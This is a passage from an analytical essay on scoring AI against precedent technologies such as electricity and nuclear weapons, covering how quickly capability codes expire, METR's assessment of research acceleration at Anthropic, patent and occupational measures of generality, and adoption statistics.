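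A combined row may also describe something that doesn't exist. If a coder takes the destructive ceiling from a frontier model and the cost from a downloaded one, AI looks as dangerous as the first and as cheap as the second. No current model fits that description, though next year's downloadable models may, since downloadable models lag frontier models by several months.

Using the maximum also tends to give broad technologies higher harm codes, because it can only rise as coders add uses. Electricity fired naval guns and powers the plants that enrich uranium. If coders count those uses, its score on destructive ceiling rises from 0 to 4 and the scale loses its lower anchor. Coders need to limit how much indirect harm they count and apply the same limit to AI and electricity, even if they see AI as an agent and electricity as a tool. Vaynman and Volpe avoid this problem in their dual-use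 dataset by excluding enabling technologies.

A third remedy is to compare only units of similar breadth, such as all of AI with all of electricity, or AI hacking tools with nuclear weapons. This prevents the submarine mistake, but breadth is close to what generality measures, so generality would do little to distinguish the matched units. The forecaster would also have to exclude nuclear weapons from any comparison with AI as a whole before looking at AI's own destructive ceiling, even though they are the only case in the set that scores a 4 on that attribute.

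For the 0-to-4 scale, a reasonable compromise is to score general-purpose models and the products built on them, and to leave out narrow software such as loan scoring. AI keeps a range of scores wherever a frontier model and a downloaded one differ. Harm scores are based on the most dangerous use, and economic scores are an average across applications, weighted by how much people use each one. Nuclear weapons stay in the comparison set even though they are much narrower than AI, so any match with them needs a second run that scores nuclear technology as a whole.

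## Scoring a technology that is still changing

A coder who has decided to score general-purpose models must also choose which year's models to score. The date hardly seems to matter for older technologies, because coders score them at maturity, knowing that electricity reached the factories, the bomb worked and the internet became cheap. But they score AI early in its development, based on both what it does now and what they expect it to do.

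This mismatch can change which precedent looks close to AI. Suppose a coder gives the AI of 2026 a 2 for generality, two points below electricity, which is the scale's anchor for 4. A coder in 1900, when few American factories ran on electric motors, might have given electricity a 1, only one point from AI. The capital intensity score for nuclear weapons also depends on the date. In December 1938 fission was a laboratory result, and a coder looking at the equipment involved would have scored it near 0, but by 1945 the right score was 4.

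Hindsight also removes mistaken expectations. Electricity scores 0 on destructive ceiling today, but an early coder who believed in electric death rays would have scored it much higher. Some of the expectations behind AI's codes may be just as wrong, and nobody can yet tell which.

### Three codes for one attribute

Writers on AI often run together three codes that need different evidence.

| Code | Evidence a coder needs | Main weakness |
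|---|---|---|
| AI as it is, on a stated date | Tests and records of use | It goes out of date |
| AI as forecast for a stated year | Trends and forecasters' estimates | The forecast may be wrong |
| AI at its limit | Arguments about what is possible in principle | No observation is likely to correct it soon |

Two coders could agree on every fact about today's AI models and every forecast about later ones, yet score AI's destructive ceiling differently. One may give it a 1 because no AI system has destroyed a city, while the other may give it a 4 because a superhuman system might kill everyone.

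The code for AI at its limit is the most comparable to the codes for electricity and nuclear weapons, whose limits people have had decades to explore, but it has the least evidence behind it. Allen and Chan's forecast that AI's cost is "potentially low" gives no year, so critics could never have shown it to be wrong, because its defenders could always ask for more time.

### Rescoring the 2017 profile

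Allen and Chan's ratings of AI are now nine years old, which is long enough to check them against events.

| Dimension | 2017 code | Evidence in late 2026 | Did the code hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | High | Models find and exploit serious software flaws, but no AI attack has done damage on a nuclear scale | Not settled |
| Cost | Diverse, but potentially low | Frontier developers spend billions of dollars, while a gaming graphics card runs models some months behind the frontier | Yes for "diverse", but "low" fits only downloaded models |
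| Complexity | Diverse, but potentially low | Frontier developers compete for scarce engineers, while amateurs can run a downloaded model | Yes, with the same split |
| Dual use | High | A model that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers | Yes |
| Difficulty of monitoring | High | Nobody can track copies of a downloaded model, though large data centres are easier to watch | Mostly |

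The rating for dual use has held up best. The "diverse" rating for cost and complexity still applies, but the range has widened so much that it now covers both a multinational company and a hobbyist. Destructive potential is the hardest to judge. The hacking results support a higher score than the systems of 2017 could have justified, but for the worst harms, the "high" rating was based on expectation then and still is.

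Most of the profile survived, but this is weak evidence that codes last. A three-level scale hides a lot of change, and a technology that starts at "high" cannot score any higher. AI has also changed a great deal since 2017 on attributes missing from the profile, such as autonomy. The surviving codes mostly describe AI as software that people can copy and use for good or ill, which was as true in 2017 as it is now.

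### How quickly capability codes expire

Codes that depend on what AI can do go out of date much faster. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. At launch, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 percent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A coder who had scored AI low on autonomy because of the launch result would have needed a different reason for that score by November.

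Astra scored its 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Either score overturns the March result, but the gap of nearly 30 points means a capability code needs to record the test setup as well as the date.

Longer records show the same trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a human programmer would need. The newsletter Understanding AI reports task lengths of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Task length increased 45-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

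Scores based on forecasts can become outdated before the year they were meant for. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel how well the best model would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the post fairly cautioned that the set had only fifteen problems, so the model had solved five. Even so, anyone who had used the panel's forecast as AI's 2030 score would have been about five years off.

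### METR's assessment of the pace at Anthropic

Whether codes keep expiring at this rate depends on how fast AI improves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that pace at one company. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

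The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When the analysis included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

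METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but that other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told the evaluators that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

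Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and its team was not unanimous. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later rise look bigger. The 2017 code of "high" for difficulty of monitoring now seems even better supported, because checking was hard even though Anthropic had invited the monitors in.

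The finding is also limited to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out this restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. A coder can reasonably conclude from METR that the pace has risen, but the twofold figure is too uncertain to use in a codebook.

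### What acceleration does to a fixed code

The faster AI improves, the sooner its capability codes go out of date. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Suppose a codebook adds one point whenever task length grows tenfold. A code would last about two years at the older rate but only one at the newer rate, which would take AI from 0 to 4 in four years. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

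Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, thinks the pace could keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms supply all the extra speed, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, research output grows with the square root of labour, so:

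required speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithms)² = 4 to 9 times

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the speed-up needed today is closer to ten. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve in informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If better models speed researchers up further, and the researchers then build better models sooner, a code that lasts a year now might last only months.

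METR's report quickly overturned some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 percent. One of them had given even odds that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, and all of them now expect it in 2027. A coder who had scored "AI in 2028" from the August forecasts would have to redo the scoring.

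The codes for electricity and nuclear weapons stay fixed while those for AI change. A forecaster who scores AI in January and reuses the result in December may therefore have the wrong nearest neighbour, even if every code was right in January. But AI's codes may change at different rates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, faster laboratory progress will make the codes for autonomy out of date well before it changes those for diffusion.

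### Dating, matching and rescoring

The easiest remedy is to record a month and a model with every code. The coder also has to say whether "AI as it is" includes models that companies use internally but have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress, while the internal models make a lasting acceleration much harder to deny. METR dated models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Few coders will have such dates, so most codes for present AI will describe released models and lag somewhat behind the internal ones.

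Coders can also score the older technologies at the stage AI has reached, using only what people knew then. If AI's development is counted from the deep learning breakthroughs of about 2012, AI in 2026 is at the stage electric power had reached in about 1895, although people dispute the starting year. Coders scoring fission as of 1939 can't forget Hiroshima, but if the codebook excludes evidence from after the cut-off date, they at least have to find a source from the time for each score.

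Another option is to code each technology by period, with one row for electricity in 1900 and another for electricity in 1929. The forecaster then looks for the period that AI most resembles and checks what happened next. Electricity, for example, took nineteen years from 1900 to supply just over half of American factory power. But extra rows give AI more chances to match one by luck, and several rows for electricity are still only one precedent.

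Finally, a codebook can name a date or event that requires everyone to score again. A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy could serve as a model. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

People disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In August the company said publicly that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. On 10 November,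 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The trigger for rescoring should be a figure that outsiders can see, and it should state whether it uses observed or expected progress. Because the measurements may fail, it also needs a fallback date on which rescoring happens anyway. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. After ARC-AGI-3, a yearly review looks too infrequent for autonomy, but it is probably frequent enough for dual use.

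### Does scoring expected AI assume the answer?

Any score for future AI is open to the objection that it assumes the forecast it is meant to inform. For example, someone who expects catastrophe may score AI in a way that makes nuclear weapons a close match. How serious this problem is depends on the question. A forecaster might use test trends to estimate what models will be able to do in 2028, then use precedents to estimate how long firms take to reorganise around a technology that capable. The precedents add information here because the score describes ability, while the forecast is about adoption. But if the question is when AI will reach that ability, the score already assumes the answer, so the forecaster has to leave it out.

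Scoring only present AI still involves a forecast, because using today's code for a later year assumes that nothing will change. Anyone who assumed this about the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 was badly wrong by November. A forecaster can run the comparison twice, once with AI as it is and once with AI as forecast for a stated year. If electricity is the closest match both times, the result doesn't depend on the expected code. If the closest match changes to nuclear weapons in the second run, the forecaster has to defend the expected code with separate evidence before using that precedent.

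## Scoring generality

Generality is the attribute on which AI looks most like electricity and least like nuclear weapons. Electricity anchors the high end of the scale, and nuclear weapons anchor the low end. Economists have debated what makes a technology general for three decades, and their work gives coders written criteria and two numerical measures.

### Criteria for a general-purpose technology

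Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general purpose technology in a 1995 paper on "engines of growth". Their three criteria are wide use, continual improvement and enabling further inventions. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar developed the idea in a 2005 book. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, lists six characteristics and works through electricity as an example. The last column applies the same list to AI.

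| Characteristic | Electricity | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Develops together with supporting technologies | Power stations and transmission lines | Yes, with chips, data centres and training methods |
| Enables other inventions | Household appliances and computers | Yes, such as coding agents and software for robots |
| Helps to transform society | Assembly lines, which led to cheap cars and suburbs | Early signs only |
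| Has no close substitute | Nothing else can run a computer | Doubtful, since people can still do most of the same work |
| Has a wide array of uses | Most of the economy | Yes, but use is uneven |
| Starts crude and improves | Early generators were weak and had few uses | Yes |

The evidence for improvement is strong. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and that the price of computing on graphics chips fell by about 24 percent a year between 2007 and 2024.

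AI scores worst on the substitutes attribute. To meet Bekar and his co-authors' standard, a technology must do a job that no other combination of technologies could do, and the whole system must fail without it. A power cut stops most of a city. If every AI model went offline tomorrow, programmers' work would be disrupted for a while, but most shops, hospitals and factories would run much as they did in 2022. This may change, because a technology can come to qualify over time. In the review's example, the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 but clearly did in 1990, and when it first qualified is debatable.

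Economic growth is deliberately not one of the six characteristics. Lasers have all six, since astronomers, shops and hospitals use lasers for things that nothing else can do. Yet they caused little disruption because they fitted into the existing economy. A high code for generality therefore does not predict an economic boom.

Economists differ on whether AI already qualifies as a general purpose technology. The OECD's *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?*, from June 2025, concludes that generative AI appears to show all three of the original characteristics. Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" for the same view, but say it is an open question whether firms will reorganise enough to make full use of it. The main dissenter is Bresnahan, who helped to invent the concept. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he argues that the early commercial uses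 of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and that it needs further innovations before it becomes general-purpose across many sectors. Coding agents, which can read and change files without a programmer approving each line, may be one of those innovations, but they are still mostly useful to people who write software, which fits his argument that AI's uses have been narrow.

### The patent generality index

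Patents cite earlier patents that they build on, so citations give a rough record of where a technology has been useful. The generality index measures how evenly those citations spread across fields. A researcher collects the later patents that cite the technology, sorts them by field, works out each field's share of the citations, squares the shares, adds them up and subtracts the total from one:

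generality index = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Suppose a technology gets 50 percent of its citations from medicine, 30 percent from transport and 20 percent from farming. Its index is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. A technology that gets 90 percent of its citations from medicine and 10 percent from transport has an index of 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The index is the chance that two citations picked at random come from different fields. It can't reach 1, because its highest value with *n* fields is 1 − 1/*n*.

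In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) calculated the generality index for AI from American patents granted between 1990 and 2019. They identified AI patents by four methods, and the index ranged from 0.73 for a machine-learning classifier that found about 595,000 patents to 0.81 for a keyword search that found about 54,000. Only 1.4 percent of the patents found by any method were found by all four. The choice of unit, in this case which patents count as AI, therefore affects calculated codes as well as those that people assign by judgement.

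A score near 0.8 is less impressive when compared with the scores of other technologies. In an earlier version of the study, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (2022), AI scored between 0.68 and 0.76, depending on the method. Biochemistry and genetic engineering together scored 0.73, computing 0.64, and all American patents 0.82. Taken literally, these figures mean that AI is about as general as genetic engineering and that computing is less general than either, which is hard to believe. The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the fields. With more than 600 narrow fields instead of a few broad ones, the four AI samples in the 2025 version all score at least 0.95, and the index barely separates one technology from another.

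The index has an even bigger problem with electricity. In a 2004 study of patent citations, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that electrical patents were less general than chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues reject the conclusion that electricity was therefore not a general-purpose technology. Inventors of household appliances seldom mentioned electricity as a necessary condition because everyone took it for granted by then, and much of the work of redesigning factories around electric motors produced no patents. The study also left out computers and communications for lack of data. These objections are convincing, and they apply to AI too. If AI becomes as ordinary as electricity, inventors will stop citing it, and its score could fall while its real generality rises. Patents therefore give only a lower bound on the number of fields a technology has spread to.

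More recent figures count patents by area of application. OECD data in PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* divide generative AI patents from 2000 to 2023 into more than twenty areas, including software (32,780), life and medical sciences (5,994), business solutions (5,473), and banking and finance (1,420). The range is wide, but software has more than five times as many patents as the next area. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) counts patent families, each of which groups the filings for one invention. Its figures, reproduced in NCIP (2026), show published generative AI families rising from about 14,000 in 2023 to over 37,800 in 2025. Citing the same WIPO research, Scherer (2026) reports in *AI patent surge signals broader global and industrial reach* that filings have spread beyond software companies to industries such as utilities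 and manufacturing. The surge is good evidence that people keep improving AI, but the spread to new industries matters more than the total for scoring breadth.

### Occupational exposure

Exposure is the share of tasks in a job that a technology could speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated it for language models in *GPTs are GPTs*, first circulated in 2023. They broke American jobs into tasks and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. Some tasks met this test with a chatbot alone, while others met it only assuming someone would build extra software around the model.

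If a job has 20 tasks, of which 4 pass with a chatbot alone and another 8 pass only with the extra software, its exposure is 20 percent counting only the first group and 60 percent counting both. Eloundou and colleagues also used a middle version that gives the second group half weight, which here comes to (4 + 4) / 20, or 40 percent. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that about 19 percent had at least half.

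These figures describe what models might do, and they date from the year GPT-4 came out. Data on actual use show a narrower pattern so far. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic matched millions of conversations with its Claude models to about 3,500 work tasks. Baily and colleagues analyzed the results and found that computing occupations and scientists account for a far larger share of the conversations than of jobs. Artists, engineers and teachers are also overrepresented. The remaining occupations, which employ 87.6 percent of workers, have about their proportional share or less. Job advertisements are similarly uneven. In May 2026, 31 percent of advertisements in the American information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with an average of 7 percent across all sectors.

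Exposure is a better guide to AI's generality than the patent index because it covers the whole labour market, including jobs in which nobody files patents. It still can't place AI on a scale with electricity at the top, because the task lists describe today's jobs, many of which would not exist without electric power. Exposure also measures only the time saved on existing tasks, so it misses the new work a technology creates.

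### Is electricity really the top of the scale?

So far the question has been whether AI is as general as electricity. Some people think it could be more general, for two reasons.

One argument for a higher score is that AI could substitute for human labour in general. Electric motors took over physical work, but people still had to decide what to make and deal with whatever went wrong. Every sector employs people, so a system able to do any job a person can do would have at least as many uses as labour has. AI's weakest result on the six characteristics, that it has a close substitute today, also supports a higher score. It has that substitute because it does what people do, and the same overlap would make it very general if it could do everything people do.

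Present use of AI falls well short of general substitution for labour. In the Claude data, programmers handed over whole tasks in more than half of their requests, but economists did so in only about 23 percent. In the rest, they used the model to help with work they were doing themselves. These are two of the occupations where AI should be strongest. General substitution is a forecast, and a scorer who relies on it has to give a year for it.

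The other reason is that AI helps to produce inventions. *Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of technology. Some, such as the light bulb, raise productivity until everyone has them. General-purpose technologies, such as the dynamo, keep raising it by making further inventions possible. Inventions in the method of invention, such as the microscope, raise it by making research more productive. Baily, Byrne and colleagues think generative AI belongs to both of the last two types. It can restore imperfect images, analyse large collections of text, simulate drugs and materials, and draft papers and grant applications.

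Helping researchers is not enough to put AI above electricity, though, because most laboratory instruments need electric power. The internet also changed how scientists communicate, and genetic engineering is a basic tool of biology. AI would stand apart if it did the inventing itself, and in 2026 it began to do so in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on about 9 percent. In the same month Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which overturned a central assumption about how hard a famous logic problem is. An internal Claude model found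 the core algorithm with no human input. An algorithm is a method, so this was an invention in the ordinary sense, and no earlier technology in the comparison set has produced one by itself.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to run an experiment. Progress is slower in medicine, where trials have to follow patients over time. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. METR's finding that AI's help probably explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up also comes from a field where researchers can test many ideas on a computer. The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI can invent in fields where a computer can check or test ideas, but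 much weaker evidence that it can do so across the economy.

### What a score of 4 hides

The top score for generality has the same limit as the top score for destructive ceiling. A coder who thinks AI is exactly as general as electricity and a coder who thinks it will replace most human labour both have to give it a 4. Their scores match even though only the second coder expects something without precedent.

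Extending the scale to 6 makes the disagreement visible:

| AI's code | Distance from electricity (4) | Distance from the internet (3) | Distance from nuclear weapons (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Raising AI's score from 4 to 6 adds two points to its distance from every precedent, so the order of the precedents stays the same. Electricity is still the closest, but it is now two points away. A forecaster using the shorter scale would see an exact match between AI and electricity on generality, and might apply electricity's base rates with more confidence than the second coder's views justify.

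Nobody has a good way to define a score of 5 or 6, because no past technology can serve as an anchor. A simpler fix is to keep the maximum at 4 and let coders write "4+" with a reason and a year. The reason matters because a coder who expects AI to work without supervision may also raise its autonomy score. The codebook should make clear which part of that expectation counts toward each attribute.

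### Codes for generality

| Technology | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4 | Most of the economy depends on it, and it has no substitute in most of its uses |
| Internet | 3 | Most sectors use it, but many of its uses have slower substitutes, such as post and telephone |
| Genetic engineering | 2 | It has many uses, mainly in medicine, farming and some industries |
| Encryption | 2 | Most digital services use it, but mainly to keep data secret and verify who sent it |
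| Nuclear weapons | 0 | They have one narrow purpose |
| AI | 3 to 4 | It meets most of the criteria, but use is uneven and people can still do most of its work |

Some coders would give the internet a 4 because the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists it beside electricity as a historical example. Genetic engineering and encryption get the same code, although genetic engineering has many uses in a few sectors and encryption has a few uses in nearly all of them. Nuclear technology as a whole, including power stations and medical uses, would get a 1.

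A 3 is the better code for AI in late 2026. A 2 would put it level with genetic engineering, which is hard to defend when programmers, scientists, artists and teachers already use the same models. A 4 is reasonable for a forecast year in which the coder expects most sectors to depend on AI. A "4+" requires evidence that AI can replace people in work well beyond software and mathematics.

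## Scoring the speed of diffusion

A technology can be as general as electricity and still take decades to spread. The 0-to-4 scale for diffusion runs from nuclear weapons at the bottom to the internet at the top. AI can score almost anywhere in the upper half, depending on what the coder counts.

### Four measures of speed

Writers use "speed of diffusion" for at least four quantities: the years from an invention to its first use, the years until a given share of people or firms use it, the share of working hours in which they use it, and the years until it raises productivity by an amount economists can detect.

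For electricity, these measures differ widely. First use came within a year of Edison's first stations, but electric motors took about 38 years to supply half of American factory power. Someone forecasting misuse cares mostly about first use, because an attacker needs only access, while someone forecasting economic growth needs to know the hours of use and the effect on productivity.

### Historical adoption lags

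The broadest historical evidence comes from Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, who studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Direct records of when a country adopted a technology are often missing, so they inferred the date from the shape of its growth. In simplified form, their model is:

log of usage = country's level + effect of income + *a* × *t* + *b* × ln(*t* − *T*)

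Here *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of adoption. The adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention. The last term makes growth fast at first and slower later. Going from 5 to 6 years after adoption adds 0.18 to ln(*t* − *T*), while going from 50 to 51 adds only 0.02. If usage is still climbing steeply, the country probably adopted the technology recently. America's curve for steam and motor ships was already fairly flat early in the record, which gives an adoption date of 1813, or 25 years after the invention. Japan's steeper curve gives 1901.

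Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of country and technology. They discarded nearly a third because the model dated adoption more than ten years before the technology's invention, and they based their results on 836 plausible and precise estimates. The average adoption lag was 47 years and the median was 35. Their published 2010 version puts the average at 45.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Each American figure below is Comin and Hobijn's average for that technology minus the US lead they report.

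| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag, Comin and Hobijn | Average lag, Fink and colleagues | US lag, Comin and Hobijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 years | 49 years | 20 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 14 years | 8 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 years | 6 years | 5 years |

The averages include many poor countries, so applying the 47-year figure to AI in the United States would be a mistake. The model also fits one typical delay to the whole history of use, so its lags don't show when a technology was first used. For example, it dates American adoption of electricity to around 1902, two decades after Edison's first customers.

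Newer technologies generally have shorter lags. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter, and they noted that this could not continue forever. Extending their line from the internet to a method invented in 2012 would give a lag of about minus four years. Fink and colleagues instead fit a percentage decline, which keeps the lag above zero. Their worldwide trend implies a lag of about nine years for the same invention date. If the invention is deep learning, the lag would end around 2021, roughly when ChatGPT arrived in late 2022.

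I would not lean hard on the trend, though some of it is surely real.

Part of the difference in lags comes from how they are measured. The 4G mobile network has an average lag of only two years, but its figures record how many people a network covers rather than how many use it. Its lag is also counted from the commercial launch in 2009, while solar power's 56-year lag is counted from a laboratory cell in 1954.

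### How many people and firms use AI

American surveys give the most detailed picture of AI use, and they disagree widely because they count different things.

| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18 percent | December 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41 percent | November 2025 |
| Workers who use it for their job every day | 12 percent | November 2025 |
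| Labour force at firms that use AI | 78 percent | November 2025 |
| Working-age adults who use generative AI outside work | 55 percent | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39 percent | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours in which people use it | 6.3 percent | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours it saves, by workers' own estimates | 2.2 percent | First quarter of 2026 |

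The first four rows come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. The other rows come from three sources that draw on the same quarterly survey of adults aged 18 to 64: FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026), the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026).

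Firm size explains most of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1 percent of firms, employ 56 percent of workers and use AI the most. The share of firms that use AI is therefore much lower than the share of people who work at such firms, even if most of those people never use the software.

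Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". When it began asking about any business function, reported use in manufacturing rose by 159 percent. The choice of respondent can reverse a ranking. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that American adoption is ahead of Europe's in surveys of workers but behind it in surveys of firms.

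AI has gained users faster than the personal computer or the internet did. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that 54.6 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached about 20 percent three years after the first mass-market model. Generative AI was also far ahead of the early internet at the same age, according to *AI's Productivity Is Finally Hitting the Real Economy* (Tsipursky, 2026). But personal computers were expensive, while a chatbot is free to try, and people who bought a computer may have used it for many more hours.

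### From three years to more than a century

The same survey can make AI look like the fastest technology on record or an ordinary one, depending on the starting year. The plausible starting years are 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name; 2012, the year of the deep learning breakthroughs; and 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Generative AI passed half of American adults in about 2025. Hours of use are much further behind. They rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of work hours over roughly seven quarters, and there are two simple ways to extend that rise to 50 percent:

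- If the share keeps rising by the same amount each year, about 1.26 percentage points, it needs another (50 − 6.3) / 1.26 ≈ 35 years and gets there in about 2061.
- If it keeps growing at the same rate, about 28 percent a year, it needs another ln(50 / 6.3) / ln(1.28) ≈ 8.4 years and gets there in about 2034.

| Threshold | Year reached | Years from 1956 | Years from 2012 | Years from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
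| Half of adults use it at all | 2025 | 69 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 percent of work hours | 2025 | 69 | 13 | 3 |
| Half of work hours, same growth rate | 2034 | 78 | 22 | 12 |
| Half of work hours, same yearly increase | 2061 | 105 | 49 | 39 |

Counting users from 2022 gives AI a diffusion time of three years, shorter than for any other technology in the comparison set. Counting hours from the same date and assuming steady yearly increases gives 39 years, close to the 38 that electric motors took to supply half of factory power. If the count starts in 1956, AI is slower than electricity on every row.

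Neither projection deserves much trust. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow an S-shaped curve when it is measured by how intensively people use them. Growth in Comin and Hobijn's model is fastest soon after adoption, so eight more years of 28 percent growth would be unusual. A fixed yearly increase could easily be too low if agents take over long tasks.

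The starting year is easier to settle. The historical data don't date electricity from the first experiments on electric current, or the internet from ARPANET in 1969, so dating AI from 1956 would start it at a much earlier stage of development than its precedents. A reasonable choice is 2012 for comparisons that measure lags from an invention, while the right year for those that measure from a mass-market product is 2022, which also fits the decision to score general-purpose models and the products built on them.

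### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

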